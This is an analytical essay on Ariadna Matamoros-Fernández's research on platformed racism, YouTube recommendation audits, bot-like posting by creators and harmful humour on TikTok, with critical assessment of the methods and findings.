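# Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández's research on automated decision-making harms at the ADM+S Centre

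## Her role at the Centre and the idea of platformed racism

Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández is a media scholar who studies racism, abuse and other harm on social media, and how the platforms' own software and rules contribute to it. She earned a journalism degree in Barcelona, a master's in Amsterdam and, in 2018, a doctorate at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. In 2017, she introduced the term "platformed racism", which other researchers still use and debate. While teaching at QUT, she was an associate investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre across nine universities.

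### The Centre and her place in it

Automated decision-making means using software to make or shape decisions, as with a bank's credit score or the order of posts in a news feed. When Australia's education minister announced the Centre in 2019, UNSW Sydney (2019) described its subject as ranging from the news people read to their medical records. The Centre began in 2020 and, according to UNSW Sydney, divides its research into programs on people, data, machines and institutions. It also focuses on news and media, health, transport and social services. Matamoros-Fernández's research fits best under news and media.

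The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency, funds the Centre, and RMIT University in Melbourne hosts it. Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre* reports $31.8 million in government funding. *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* (Dela Cruz, 2021) gives a total of up to $71 million over seven years; contributions from universities and partners presumably make up the difference. The partners include the Australian Red Cross, the German group AlgorithmWatch and Google Australia, whose parent company owns YouTube, one of the platforms Matamoros-Fernández studies.

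The ADM+S (2025) membership policy defines associate investigators as researchers who take part in Centre projects "with specific deliverables" and contribute in their own area of expertise. The Centre's leader at a member university nominates them, and the Centre's executive committee decides. Their support comes from a university, a partner organisation or another source, and the policy directly offers them at most a small amount of travel money. Affiliates have no deliverables and are not eligible for Centre funding. So readers can't tell from either title, or from "ADM+S" beside an author's name on a paper, whether the Centre funded a given study.

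Her online profiles give different titles, mostly because they date from different times. The biography on an older QUT page, *Dr Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez*, describes her as a senior lecturer and associate investigator, but the same page also lists her as an adjunct. A newer QUT page, *Assoc Prof Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez*, describes both posts as past and lists her as joining University College Dublin (UCD) as an associate professor in January 2025. ADM+S now lists her as an affiliate on its page *Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández*. Under ADM+S policy, associate investigators are "usually" based in Australia, so the new title fits the move, though the two changes may not have happened in the same month. The UCD Centre for Digital Policy calls her an "Affiliate Investigator", which mixes two categories that ADM+S keeps separate.

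Two of her grants came from ARC schemes separate from the Centre's own grant. An early-career fellowship paid for her research on harmful humour from 2023 to 2025. She also works with colleagues at QUT and the University of Sydney on an ARC Discovery Project (DP240102939) about Australians' experiences of "algorithmic culture" on TikTok. Discovery grants go to individual researchers and teams, but they are easy to confuse with the Centre's funding, partly because the Centre publicises those its members receive. ADM+S (2025) reported that its members contributed to nine of the 536 projects the ARC announced that October.

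The UCD Centre for Digital Policy also names Meta and the Volkswagen Foundation among her research funders. Meta owns Facebook and WhatsApp, both subjects of her research. She has advised Meta and Google as well as two regulators, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Britain's Ofcom. This suggests that companies and regulators wanted to hear from her, but her profiles don't describe the advice or show whether they changed anything afterwards.

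### Recommendation, moderation and audits

Most of this research concerns two kinds of automated decision. One is made by recommender systems, which select and rank what a user sees. Typically, a recommender system scores each post or video by how likely the user is to click, watch or share it, and shows the highest-scoring ones first. The company chooses what to predict, and users' behaviour provides the data, so a particular post can spread without anyone intending it to.

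Content moderation is the removal, demotion or labelling of what users post. Marshall (2021), in *Algorithmic misogynoir in content moderation practice*, describes the usual process. Machine-learning models screen each new post. If they find no problem, the post goes up. If they find a violation, the platform labels, blocks or removes it, and human reviewers decide doubtful cases. The reviewers' decisions then become training data, so the models can learn the reviewers' blind spots.

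Outsiders can rarely inspect either kind of system. Researchers usually work around this with an algorithm audit, in which they give the system chosen inputs (such as the same starting video every day for months), record the outputs and look for patterns. An audit can establish what a system did under those conditions, but it doesn't reveal the code and often doesn't explain why the system behaved as it did.

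### Adam Goodes and the 2017 article

Goodes, an Indigenous star of the Australian Football League (AFL), played for the Sydney Swans and spoke out against racism. Crowds booed him repeatedly in 2015, and he retired that year. The Australian Human Rights Commission says that the league, the media and many people in the sport routinely denied that the booing was racist. The AFL apologised in 2019 for failing to deal with the racism.

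It was easy to deny that the booing of Goodes was racist because booing has no words. SBS reported at the time that his critics insisted race had nothing to do with the crowd's hostility, while his supporters asked what else could explain it. Even the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), which was collecting racist posts about Goodes from Facebook and Twitter, said that not all of the booing came from racism. It worried that the booing seemed to give public licence to the people attacking him.

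This made the controversy a good case for studying disguised racism. In *Platformed racism*, Matamoros-Fernández (2017) followed it across Twitter, Facebook and YouTube using issue mapping, which meant tracing the actors involved, the themes they raised and the objects they shared. She found that users amplified racist abuse and disguised it, often as humour, and that the platforms' features and algorithms helped both open and veiled hate speech circulate.

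Matamoros-Fernández uses the term "platformed racism" for racism that arises from platforms' design, business models and policies together with their users' habits. The term describes platforms as "amplifiers and manufacturers of racist discourse", and it also describes platform governance, the rules and enforcement through which companies can reproduce or address inequality. She was challenging the companies' view of themselves as neutral carriers. Leurs and Zimmer (2017), in *Platform values*, the introduction to the journal issue in which her article appeared, grouped it with studies of Wikipedia and gig work that make a similar case that operators' decisions and users' habits jointly set a platform's values.

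Platform design, users and moderation all play a part in a made-up but typical case, in which someone posts a racist meme about Goodes on Facebook. The meme contains no slur, only a joke about a footballer, so the person who posted it can deny meaning anything by it. Sharing it takes one tap, and the feed ranks posts partly by the response they get, so friends who laugh push it up the feed, and opponents who comment to object may do the same. 2SER, a Sydney radio station, introduced an interview with Matamoros-Fernández by making a similar point, that searching, scrolling and laughing at memes can all enable racist content. Moderation software that looks for slurs won't flag the meme, so someone has to report it, as OHPI was asking its supporters to do. A reviewer, possibly on another continent, then has to recognise an insult that depends on Australian history. If the reviewer misses it,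 the meme stays up and the platform appears to approve of it. Removing the meme also removes the evidence that it was posted.

That last difficulty is close to one of her own findings. Software, policies, moderators and users all played a part in editing the Goodes material, and this division of responsibility obscured the amount and type of abuse.

### The 2021 review

Matamoros-Fernández based the general concept of platformed racism on one controversy in one country, which is a narrow base. Her QUT publication list includes later studies of other cases, among them racist discourse on Facebook in Belgium (2018) and a WhatsApp meme (2020). In *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media* (2021), she and Farkas reviewed 104 articles, picking up from a 2013 review by the sociologist Jessie Daniels. They asked which countries and platforms researchers had studied, which methods they had used, and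 what the main methodological and ethical problems were. They also asked how far researchers drew on critical race perspectives, which treat racism as built into institutions as well as held by individuals.

Their review found that research focused on too few places and platforms, that researchers seldom reflected on their own relation to what they were studying, and that few engaged with critical race perspectives. Zuzunaga Zegarra (2024), in *Racism in the Platformized Cultural Industries*, cites the review among her sources for the claim that most existing work concerns the United States. *Online networks of racial hate* (2018), an earlier survey of ten years of research, also found that methods were narrow. Most of the studies it covered were qualitative analyses of online text, and few gave much attention to the people targeted.

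The point about critical race perspectives needs more care than the one about geography. Research that mostly covers one country plainly cannot represent the others, but a low count of articles using critical race perspectives shows only that researchers seldom use them. Determining whether their results suffered would require going back to the individual studies.

### What the term adds to "algorithmic bias"

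"Algorithmic bias" usually means that a system's outputs systematically disadvantage some group, as when a moderation model wrongly flags one group's posts more often than another's. Comparing error rates can reveal this kind of bias, but it would miss the Goodes meme. A feed could apply the same formula to every post, with equal error rates for every group, and still show a racist joke to a large audience because the formula rewards whatever gets a reaction. The concept of platformed racism covers this case because it includes both the choice of what to reward and how people make use of that choice.

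WhatsApp is a starker example. In *'El Negro de WhatsApp' meme, digital blackface, and racism on social media*, Matamoros-Fernández (2020) connected a meme popular in Spain to a long tradition of treating Black bodies as commodities. No recommender decides which messages spread in private chats, and encryption keeps the company from reading them, so the term "algorithmic bias" hardly applies. She argued that encrypted services facilitate and amplify what the sociologists Leslie Picca and Joe Feagin call the "backstage" of racism, which means a company can contribute to it through design alone.

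Because the term is so broad, it does not distinguish the platform's contribution from racism that users brought with them. Matamoros-Fernández describes the two as entangled, and her method could not have separated them. Following one event on three sites helps a little, because differences between the sites may reflect their design, but the sites also have different users. To isolate Facebook's share, a researcher would need to know how far the same posts by the same people would have travelled under a different design, and could not learn this from the traces people leave online.

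Marshall applies the concept of platformed racism to Black women whose posts and accounts platforms remove, including Shana V. White, a computer science educator. Twitter permanently banned White in April 2021, restored her account that evening after an appeal, and banned it again days later. Marshall thinks the pattern is racist and sexist, but she too grants that nobody outside the platforms knows how much of it comes from algorithms and how much from other users reporting the posts.

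Some later researchers have removed the ambiguity by dropping half of the idea. *#Coronavirus or #Chinesevirus?!* (2020), a study of racist hashtags, defines platformed racism as something users build and amplify through the features that platforms provide. *Multidimensional racism classification during COVID-19* defines it as people's use of those features to copy and extend offline inequality. Both definitions leave out business models and moderation policies, and it is hard to see what the new term is for without them.

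Zuzunaga Zegarra keeps more of the idea of platformed racism. She analysed 64 written survey answers and 12 interviews with racialised content creators in Canada, drawing on Matamoros-Fernández's work alongside theories of racial capitalism, institutional racism and algorithmic bias. She concludes that creators face racism from the industry, algorithms and harassers at once. Her evidence is what creators told her, and she acknowledges that opaque systems give rise to folklore that people come to treat as fact. I would not rely on their accounts to establish what an algorithm did, but they are good evidence of how the creators experience their work.

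*Platform Racism*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, divides the idea differently. It keeps "platformed racism" for the amplification of racist talk and proposes "platform racism" for company policies that play down racism. This is a little unfair to Matamoros-Fernández, since governance was one of her two meanings from the start, but the essay's main example is useful. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of digital fingerprints, which lets members detect and block copies of known terrorist images and videos. To decide what belonged in it, they relied on a United Nations sanctions list that had no right-wing extremists on it. Most of the fingerprints were therefore of jihadist material, and far-right content was added only after particular attacks, beginning with the 2019 mosque shootings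 in Christchurch. Because this gap results from the companies' use of that list, one can identify their contribution without knowing anything about users' attitudes.

Ranking and everyday use are harder to separate. *Platform-mediated racialization*, a case study of rural Chinese wig sellers and their Black customers on the trading site Alibaba, offers terms for describing them. It distinguishes "presumptive" racialisation, the ideas sellers already hold, from "interactive" racialisation, which takes shape as they trade through the site. Sellers identified American, British and French customers by nationality but grouped the rest together as "African clients". In practice the two kinds overlapped, because sellers short of time mixed their own assumptions with the site's categories. An audit can separate the system's effects from the user's behaviour more clearly, at least for recommendations,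 because researchers can hold that behaviour fixed and observe what the system does. Matamoros-Fernández and four colleagues published a study of YouTube's recommendations in 2021.

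## YouTube: what its recommender promoted and how creators sought visibility

When a YouTube video ends, another usually starts. A recommender system picks it and lists it in advance as "up next". Critics blamed this feature for drawing viewers towards conspiracy theories and political extremism, and in 2019 YouTube announced three changes. It would recommend a wider range of topics, so that watching one cookie recipe didn't lead to endless cookie videos. It would demote "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules. It would also show "authoritative" sources more prominently, such as trusted news outlets during some breaking news events.

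Outsiders had little public data to check either the criticism or the promises. Matamoros-Fernández collected some for *What's “Up Next”?* (2021) with Joanne Gray, Louisa Bartolo, Jean Burgess and Nicolas Suzor, all at QUT. ADM+S and QUT's Digital Media Research Centre funded the project.

### How the team collected recommendations

The team chose three search terms. "Coronavirus" was a news topic full of misinformation, where YouTube had the most reason to favour authoritative sources. "Feminism" had long been contentious on the site, and "beauty" was included for comparison as a topic less connected to party politics.

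Every day for 47 days, from 7 March to 22 April 2020, a program searched YouTube for each term and saved 20 videos, sorted by upload date. A second program recorded the top five recommendations beside each of those videos, then repeated this twice, each time starting from the recommendations it had just recorded. The three rounds gave up to 100, 500 and 2,500 recommendations, for a maximum of 3,100 a day for each term, or 145,700 per term over the whole period.

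The second program used an Australian internet address and no cookies, so YouTube treated it as a visitor in Australia with no viewing history. For each day and step, the team listed the ten most recommended videos and channels, leaving out any that were recommended only once that day. They tracked these lists over time and examined the most frequent entries by hand.

### What YouTube recommended

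The recommended videos changed over time, but many of the same channels kept appearing. The percentages below are shares of the videos and channels that made the daily top tens at the first step, a much smaller group than everything YouTube recommended.

| Search term | Videos recommended on more than one day | Channels recommended on more than one day | Most recommended channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
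| Coronavirus | 5.7% | 49.4% | NBC News |
| Feminism | 11.9% | 23.8% | TEDx Talks |
| Beauty | 20% | 31.4% | 5-Minute Crafts |

Some of this gap results from the counting method. NBC News can appear on 30 days with 30 different videos, so channels will tend to last longer than videos even if the recommender ignores who uploaded each video. The difference between topics is more informative. The channel figure is almost nine times the video figure for "coronavirus", compared with twice for "feminism". This is consistent with large news organisations constantly publishing about coronavirus.

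Those organisations dominated the "coronavirus" results, and US channels took 14 or 15 of the top 20 places at each step. This is close to what YouTube had promised, but large news channels are not always reliable. Fox News, which Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues describe as important in spreading Covid-19 misinformation, rose from 17th at the first step to 7th at the third. The sixth most recommended video at the first step came from New Tang Dynasty, an Epoch Media Group outlet, and showed the discredited scientist Judy Mikovits raising questions about where the virus came from.

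The channels of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) didn't appear at any step. The WHO was posting videos at the time, and on 2 April YouTube had urged creators to base their coronavirus material on sources like these. In *Coronavirus EXPLAINED*, Marchal and Au (2020) found that YouTube's search results also rarely if ever included the channels of the WHO or Britain's National Health Service. News outlets and independent creators ran four-fifths of the channels they found. Since the two teams studied different parts of the site, the absence probably isn't a product of either method. Popularity may explain it, because the WHO and CDC channels each had under a million subscribers, fewer than nearly all the news channels at the top of the list.

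For "feminism", none of the top 20 channels at any step described itself as feminist. The first that did was a South Korean channel ranked 37th at the second step. Jordan Peterson, a psychologist and prominent critic of feminism, appeared in several of the most recommended videos, including an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan in which he attacked women's studies departments. Indian channels mocking the actress Neha Dhupia also did well, after her comments on violence against women caused a row that March.

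Rogan's own channel rose from 16th at the first step to 2nd at the second and third. The first ranking is less reliable because it is based on seven recommendations, the same number as three other channels had, while the later rankings are based on 56 and 286. However, the team gave most weight to the first step because viewers are most likely to see those videos, and Rogan was prominent only at the later steps, which fewer viewers would reach.

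The team suggested that the anti-feminist results might reflect a "data void", a subject with so little relevant material that a few determined creators can dominate it. The recommendations for "feminism" seem to fit this explanation, since they included a talk on the mathematics of weight loss and a 2015 lecture on the dangers of wireless radiation. But popular feminist channels existed, and the study's design may have made them harder to find. The team started from the newest uploads, so the chain of recommendations depended on who was posting about feminism that month. Someone who searched for "feminism" with YouTube's default settings would have started from different videos.

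The "beauty" results were mostly commercial. Channels in the "5-Minute" family, which belong to a company that critics accuse of gaming YouTube's algorithm, took eight or nine of the top 20 places. Their most recommended video was about cooking. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues noted that few people of colour appeared in the top videos and concluded that YouTube had increased variety without dealing with diversity of race or gender.

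That remark is the study's closest link to platformed racism, but the evidence for it is thin. The team gave no count of who appeared, and their lists of the five most recommended "beauty" videos at each step contain only ten different videos, four of them about cooking or kitchens. A finding about race in beauty content would need a larger sample and an explicit method for coding race.

### Observability and "ranking cultures"

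The team called their approach platform observability, which means holding platforms to account by watching how their systems behave over time. The term comes from Rieder and Hofmann's *Towards platform observability* (2020), a response to laws and proposals that would make companies disclose how their algorithms work. Rieder and Hofmann thought disclosure would explain less than its supporters hoped.

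Their example is a spam filter. Users mark emails as spam, and the filter learns how strongly each word is associated with spam. Every word then contributes a little to each decision, so even someone with the full code can't easily tell why a particular email was blocked. YouTube's recommendations are much harder to explain. One model selects hundreds of candidate videos from the whole site and another ranks them. Both learn from what billions of users do, so the recommendations keep changing.

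Rieder and Hofmann therefore wanted regulation to secure the conditions for continuous observation, including the skills to interpret what observers find. The 2021 study illustrates the need for this. Its data ends on 22 April because YouTube changed the interface that the first program relied on, and the team could no longer search for new uploads in real time. *Outside the Black Box*, a later paper on the European Union's Digital Services Act, notes that observers need access to content, but that it can be hard to separate public from private discussion.

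Matamoros-Fernández had helped develop the method before the Centre existed. In *From ranking algorithms to ‘ranking cultures’*, Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina (2018) followed YouTube's search results for seven queries over 44 days in the summer of 2016. They scored the daily change in the top 20 results from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to changes near the top. Results for "islam australia" hardly changed, averaging 0.02, while those for "trump" averaged 0.8.

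"Islam" was also volatile, at 0.71, and its rankings changed with the news. After the Orlando nightclub shooting on 12 June, new videos by popular YouTubers hostile to Islam rose to the top, ahead of mainstream news channels. From 20 June, videos by Muslim YouTubers and Islamic educational channels briefly took the top places. Hostile voices dominated again in quieter periods, although some conciliatory videos stayed in the top 20 throughout. Rieder and colleagues called the creators who benefited most from these rankings "niche entrepreneurs", people who post often to a loyal audience and whose videos outrank others with more views. The pattern didn't hold for "islam australia", which returned a balance of pro- and anti-Islam sources. *Comparing Platform "Ranking Cultures" Across Languages* (Moe, 2019) later applied the approach to searches about Islam in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

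Matamoros-Fernández and her colleagues used "ranking cultures" to mean that the company, creators and viewers produce a ranking together, much as a platform and its users jointly produce platformed racism. They declined to say how much each contributed, which seems wise given their own statistics. Over six days of results for "refugees", the correlation between changes in the ranking and public search interest was −0.75, but it became +0.45 when they shifted one series by a day.

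### How far the 2021 results go

YouTube's own stars outranked news organisations in most of the 2016 searches, while news organisations dominated the "coronavirus" recommendations in 2020. This difference is weak evidence that YouTube's 2019 promises had an effect, because one study covered search and the other recommendations, and no topic in 2016 resembled the start of a pandemic. The 2021 team also had no recommendations from before the changes, so they could check whether YouTube's output fitted its promises but not whether the promises had changed anything.

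Like its predecessor, the 2021 study was meant to describe outcomes, not identify their causes. In places the authors go a little further, writing that YouTube clearly decides that some topics, such as vaccination and elections, deserve heavy intervention and that others, such as gender and beauty, matter less. That may well be right, and it fits YouTube's own announcements. But a recommender that simply favoured new videos from popular channels could also have filled the "coronavirus" list with large news organisations.

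The programs recorded what YouTube offered, but the study did not measure what people chose to watch or whether it changed their minds. When the team started, researchers already disagreed about how people reached extreme content. Some had found chains of recommendations leading to it, while others thought people mostly reached it through their own searches.

Personalisation is the biggest gap, as the authors acknowledge. A more recent audit gives some idea of what a study can miss without it. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. They wrote programs that posed as children or adults, gave each a viewing history of ten videos in one of the two languages, then let it browse for eight steps.

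Programs that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mainly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step YouTube was recommending more videos in English, and more without any words, than in Kyrgyz. They ended up with less Kyrgyz content than a new visitor would get. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos probably doesn't explain this, because two channels alone had over 1,300 hours of children's material. The programs clicked at random, which a real child wouldn't do, but programs posing as Kyrgyz-speaking adults also clicked at random, and their recommendations stayed mostly Kyrgyz.

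An audit without viewing histories, like the one in 2021, would have missed this, because new visitors in the capital, Bishkek, got about as many recommendations in Kyrgyz as in Russian. Escher and colleagues also counted who appeared on screen, which had not been done for the remark about beauty videos. Kyrgyz research assistants labelled the apparent ethnicity of the people in 4,424 Russian-language videos and found ethnically Kyrgyz people in only 2.7% of them.

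The results of either audit may not hold elsewhere. The Kyrgyzstan team expected to see a lot of French when they repeated their test in Algeria, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that they focused heavily on Western countries, English and a few platforms. They point out that the same algorithm will give different results in different places because the available content differs. The 2021 study has the same bias, since it used an Australian address and its results were mostly in English.

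Another later study, *Chameleon Channels* (2025), casts doubt on how the 2021 team judged authority. YouTube never defined the word, so the team used several stand-ins, including subscriber counts. The 2025 study examines channels sold through online marketplaces. A buyer can replace a channel's name, description and all its videos, while YouTube's internal identifier for the channel stays the same. If subscribers stay too, a large following may show only that somebody paid for it. This doesn't affect NBC News, but it matters for less familiar channels. The trade has grown since 2020, and one marketplace, Fameswap, has expanded almost ninefold since researchers first described it in 2022.

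The 2021 study therefore records what YouTube recommended to one kind of visitor in the spring of 2020. It is useful as history, particularly for the start of the pandemic, but it can't show what the site recommends now.

### Acting like a bot

Creators can get an audience by buying a channel, but new creators without money have to attract attention themselves. The 2021 study suggests this was difficult. Nearly all the channels YouTube recommended most were among the less than 1% of channels with the largest followings, and a channel needed 1,000 subscribers before it could earn anything from advertising.

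In *Acting like a bot as a defiance of platform power*, Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Alpert (2024) examined how some YouTubers responded. They studied how people shared YouTube videos on Twitter from February to May 2020, a period that includes all 47 days of the "up next" study. They focused on YouTube because it had a clear system for paying creators. The UCD Centre for Digital Policy lists the article as part of a journal issue on automated decision-making. That subject is close to the ADM+S Centre's, but this doesn't establish that ADM+S funded the research.

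The researchers were interested in behaviour that was "inauthentic" in the platforms' sense, meaning that people posted the way a bot might. In an invented example, a new YouTuber makes a video about the lockdown and pastes the same link, with the same few words, under 50 popular tweets about the virus. She is a real person promoting her own work, but an automated filter may flag her as spam software.

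Platforms were relying on such filters more than ever in those months. They had introduced new, mostly automated moderation because of the pandemic, along with new policies on appropriate conduct. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues argue that these measures may have affected new creators trying to get noticed. They interpret the bot-like posting as defiance, because platforms claim the power to decide what counts as authentic and these creators ignored the platforms' definition for commercial gain.

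"Defiance" reasonably describes the posting, since the creators did what the rules discouraged. It is harder to support as an account of their motives, because someone who posts a link 50 times may want views and never have thought about the platform's idea of authenticity. Tweets alone usually won't reveal the motive, and interviews with the creators would be better evidence.

Other research supports the point that people can look like bots. In *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) studied repetitive posting on Reddit. They call all such posting "botting", whether people do it by hand, use some software or automate it fully. They also consider motives beyond the commercial and fame-seeking ones that earlier research had found.

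Sometimes the repetition isn't deliberate. In a short blog post, *A quick & clear demonstration of why the general public*, Muffett explains that YouTube's share button automatically copied a video's title into the tweet, so hundreds of strangers could post identical words without coordinating or trying to promote anything. A filter that treats identical wording as a sign of a bot would flag them along with the spammers.

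## Humour: when a lawful joke counts as an online harm

Jokes on TikTok normally spread by copying, whereas posting copied text on Twitter can make a person look like a bot. TikTok's "Use This Sound" feature lets users perform their own version of a video over its original audio. In *Humor That Harms?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Rodriguez and Wikström (2022) studied how racist jokes circulated this way early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people of Asian descent faced abuse and violence in many countries. A QUT scheme for early-career researchers funded Matamoros-Fernández's work on the study.

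### Racist memes on TikTok

The team wrote a program that collected 6,544 videos tagged #coronavirus between January and June 2020. It used TikTok's website without logging in, to avoid personalised recommendations. The researchers kept the 1,286 videos that also had certain other tags, such as #funny, #asian, #china or #australia. They then dropped videos in languages other than English and any that had since become private or unavailable. They judged that 93 of the remaining 639 videos, about one in seven, contained racist stereotypes.

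That figure doesn't measure how common racism was on TikTok. Choosing tags like #chinacoronavirus probably raised it, while the absence of 252 unavailable videos may have lowered it, if TikTok had already removed some of the worst. The authors say the original collection can be considered a random selection of what Australians were likely to see, but it was what TikTok showed a visitor who wasn't logged in. The study is better evidence of the forms the jokes took.

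Many used the "yellow peril", an old Western stereotype of Asians as a threat. In one skit, a man on a Sydney train swore as it passed through Strathfield, a suburb with a large Chinese population, and the other passengers started coughing. In others, people received parcels from China and set them on fire or threw them off a balcony. Some blamed the pandemic on Chinese people eating bats.

Other videos were parodies. In one, a white man bowed with his hands pressed together, then ate a "bat" made from a black sock. This is yellowface, in which non-Asian performers play Asian caricatures. "Use This Sound" let users do this without a costume. One Asian creator had posted three videos in an exaggerated accent, and other users, often white teenagers and children, lip-synced to his voice. The team also found digital blackface, in which others use Black people's voices and images for comic effect.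 One such video, with 368,000 likes, cut from a baby bat to a remix of the rapper Cardi B shouting about coronavirus.

Some of these judgements are debatable. In one video a white creator joked about how badly 2020 had started, lip-syncing to a Black woman saying "Can I live?" Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues argue that the woman's voice became the target of the joke, even if the creator didn't intend it. They applied a theory that white listeners learn to hear certain voices as funny, but the study didn't test whether viewers found her voice funny.

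The researchers blamed TikTok's design as well as its users. The "Use This Sound" feature made it easy to borrow a voice without crediting anyone, and the platform's rules did not specify in detail when humour could cause harm. This fits Matamoros-Fernández's earlier idea of platformed racism. As with the Goodes study, the method couldn't separate the platform's contribution from the users', and the researchers did not claim that the memes directly caused violence.

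### The argument for treating some jokes as harmful

Racist jokes like these are often legal, but Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023) argued in *Humour as an online safety issue* that platforms should still respond to some of them. They called such jokes "legal but harmful", a phrase from a draft British law.

Their argument starts from the ambiguity of humour. People being ironic say things they don't believe, so the words alone are a poor guide to what a joke means. Intent is especially hard to judge online, where people share jokes without their original context.

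The authors also argue that the harm from ridicule accumulates. One joke about eating bats may do little, but hearing it repeatedly can wear a person down. They cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who points out that environmental law already recognises this kind of harm in pollution, which builds up over time and affects many people even when nobody can trace the damage to a single act.

Finally, they argue that humour can harm a group's equal standing. The legal scholar Jeremy Waldron distinguishes hurting people's feelings from attacking their dignity, by which he means their social standing. A joke can contribute to an attack on dignity even if the person it mocks never hears it.

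The resulting definition covers humour that targets historically marginalised people and "undermines their assurance as to equal status in the community". It applies whatever the speaker intended and whether or not the target is upset. "Speaker" includes people who share the joke as well as the person who made it.

Much of the disagreement is about the difference between harm and offence. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and treated some racist jokes under a separate principle of offence. The philosopher Melina Constantine Bell replies that, given modern research on prejudice and discrimination, harm is the better category for such jokes. The 2023 article follows Bell and says platforms could sometimes verify the harm "objectively" if they had enough context.

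"Objectively" is too strong. Context can show who told a joke and whether it repeats an old racist stereotype, but not whether it lowered anyone's standing. The authors rely on other people's psychological research for evidence of the effects of such jokes, including studies that found such humour increased tolerance of discrimination and violence. Because the definition doesn't require anyone to be upset, it is also hard to say what evidence would show that a joke it covers was harmless. The definition is easier to defend as a rule about risk, which, like a speed limit, applies even when nobody gets hurt.

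Evidence from the people targeted would help, and she planned to collect some in her next project. Her Australian Research Council fellowship (DE230101558), which did not fund the two earlier studies, provided $400,000 over three years to study how harmful humour affects women's wellbeing online. According to Dela Cruz (2022), in *Dr Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández receives Discovery Early Career Research Award 2023*, the plan combined social theory and social media analysis with interviews. It also aimed to produce workable moderation principles that would reduce harm without restricting healthy expression. Interviews could show how repeated jokes affect individual women, though they would be weaker evidence about women's standing as a group.

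### One joke, two speakers

The 2023 article recommends using two ideas from the feminist philosopher Linda Alcoff to identify harmful jokes. Positionality is the speaker's social position, including race, gender and class, relative to the people in the joke. Discursive context is the other speech and practices that the joke is connected to. QUT's *Using positionality to assess humor and power on social media* explains that comedians make a similar distinction between "punching up" at people with more power and "punching down" at those with less.

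In an invented example, a Chinese Australian woman posts a TikTok video in March 2020. In it, she coughs on a crowded bus, everyone moves away, and she says in a thick accent, "Plenty of seats now!" A white Australian man then taps "Use This Sound" and films himself on another bus miming to her recording.

The positionality test separates the two videos because she is joking about treatment she might really get, while he is imitating a group with less power than his own. The context may differ too. Perhaps her other videos are about racism on public transport, and people reply with their own experiences, while his is one of a series of skits about running away from Asian people who cough. On this approach his video is likely to be harmful and hers isn't, even though the audio is identical.

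The two tests can also conflict, so positionality alone doesn't excuse a joke. Suppose the woman posts only the accent, for an audience that comes to laugh at it. Her position hasn't changed, but the context is now much closer to the man's. The TikTok study found a similar case in the Asian creator whose voice others borrowed, and described his own videos as arguably a subtle form of yellowface.

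The 2023 article also discusses a 2018 cartoon by the Australian cartoonist Mark Knight, which showed the tennis champion Serena Williams losing her temper at an umpire. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues accept that Knight was punching up by criticising a famous athlete's behaviour. They still consider the cartoon harmful because it resembled racist drawings from the era of US segregation and used the stereotype of the angry Black woman.

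A ban on all mock accents would avoid these judgements, but it would remove the woman's first video along with the man's. Matsuda-Rivero (2025), in *Clapping Back on TikTok*, analysed 56 videos about people of both Black and Asian descent. Creators with that background made 47 of them, and more than half of these referred directly or indirectly to racism. Moderation that reacts to racial language or stereotypes without considering the speaker could easily remove such jokes. The 2023 article treats the wrongful removal of critical or harmless humour as a risk to society too.

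Using the tests at scale would be difficult because a video often doesn't reveal the speaker's position. A moderator would have to guess the speaker's ethnicity from a face, a name or earlier posts. Asking users to declare it would give the platform sensitive data, and some people would lie. Even the TikTok researchers, who had only 639 videos to code, could not always tell which group a parody targeted. The 2023 article concedes that moderators could probably apply the tests only case by case. The tests are therefore more practical for appeals and disputed cases than for screening every new post.

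Facebook has tried a simpler approach, giving hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people higher priority than hate speech against men or white people. This accounts for who is targeted without requiring anyone to identify the speaker. However, outsiders often can't check how well such systems work.

The TikTok study called automated tools "especially inadequate" for understanding humour, citing research from 2020 on the risks of automated moderation to LGBTQ users, including drag queens. That research predates today's large language models, which can consider a caption, a transcript and earlier posts together, so it is poor evidence of what software can do now. A useful test would give a model the same joke from different speakers, as in the bus example, and compare its decisions with those of people from the group being mocked. Even a model that did well would have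 trouble judging jokes from accounts that revealed nothing about their owners.

### What the platforms' rules covered

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues also compared how four platforms' rules dealt with humour. In August 2022, they searched the rules for 17 terms, such as "joke", "mock" and "satire". They also included other policies, such as Facebook's ban on blackface.

| Platform | Examples of humour the rules restricted | Examples of humour the rules protected |
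| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Blackface; mocking victims of hate crimes | Satire that criticises the offending material |
| Twitter | Misleading election posts, even satirical ones | Parody accounts; satire unlikely to confuse people |
| YouTube | Harassment excused as "joking" | Scripted satire and stand-up comedy |
| TikTok | Degrading statements meant to mock an individual | Satire in some circumstances; parody accounts |

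Facebook's rules were the most detailed. The other three platforms mostly gave examples of overt hate, so it was unclear how they would treat a demeaning joke. All four protected satire or parody without properly defining either. Courts have a similar problem, and the authors cite legal research showing that judges often use the two terms interchangeably.

The comparison covers companies' written rules, not their enforcement, and the rules have changed since, including at Meta in 2025. The keyword search may also have missed relevant rules that use other words, such as "stereotype", which was not a search term.

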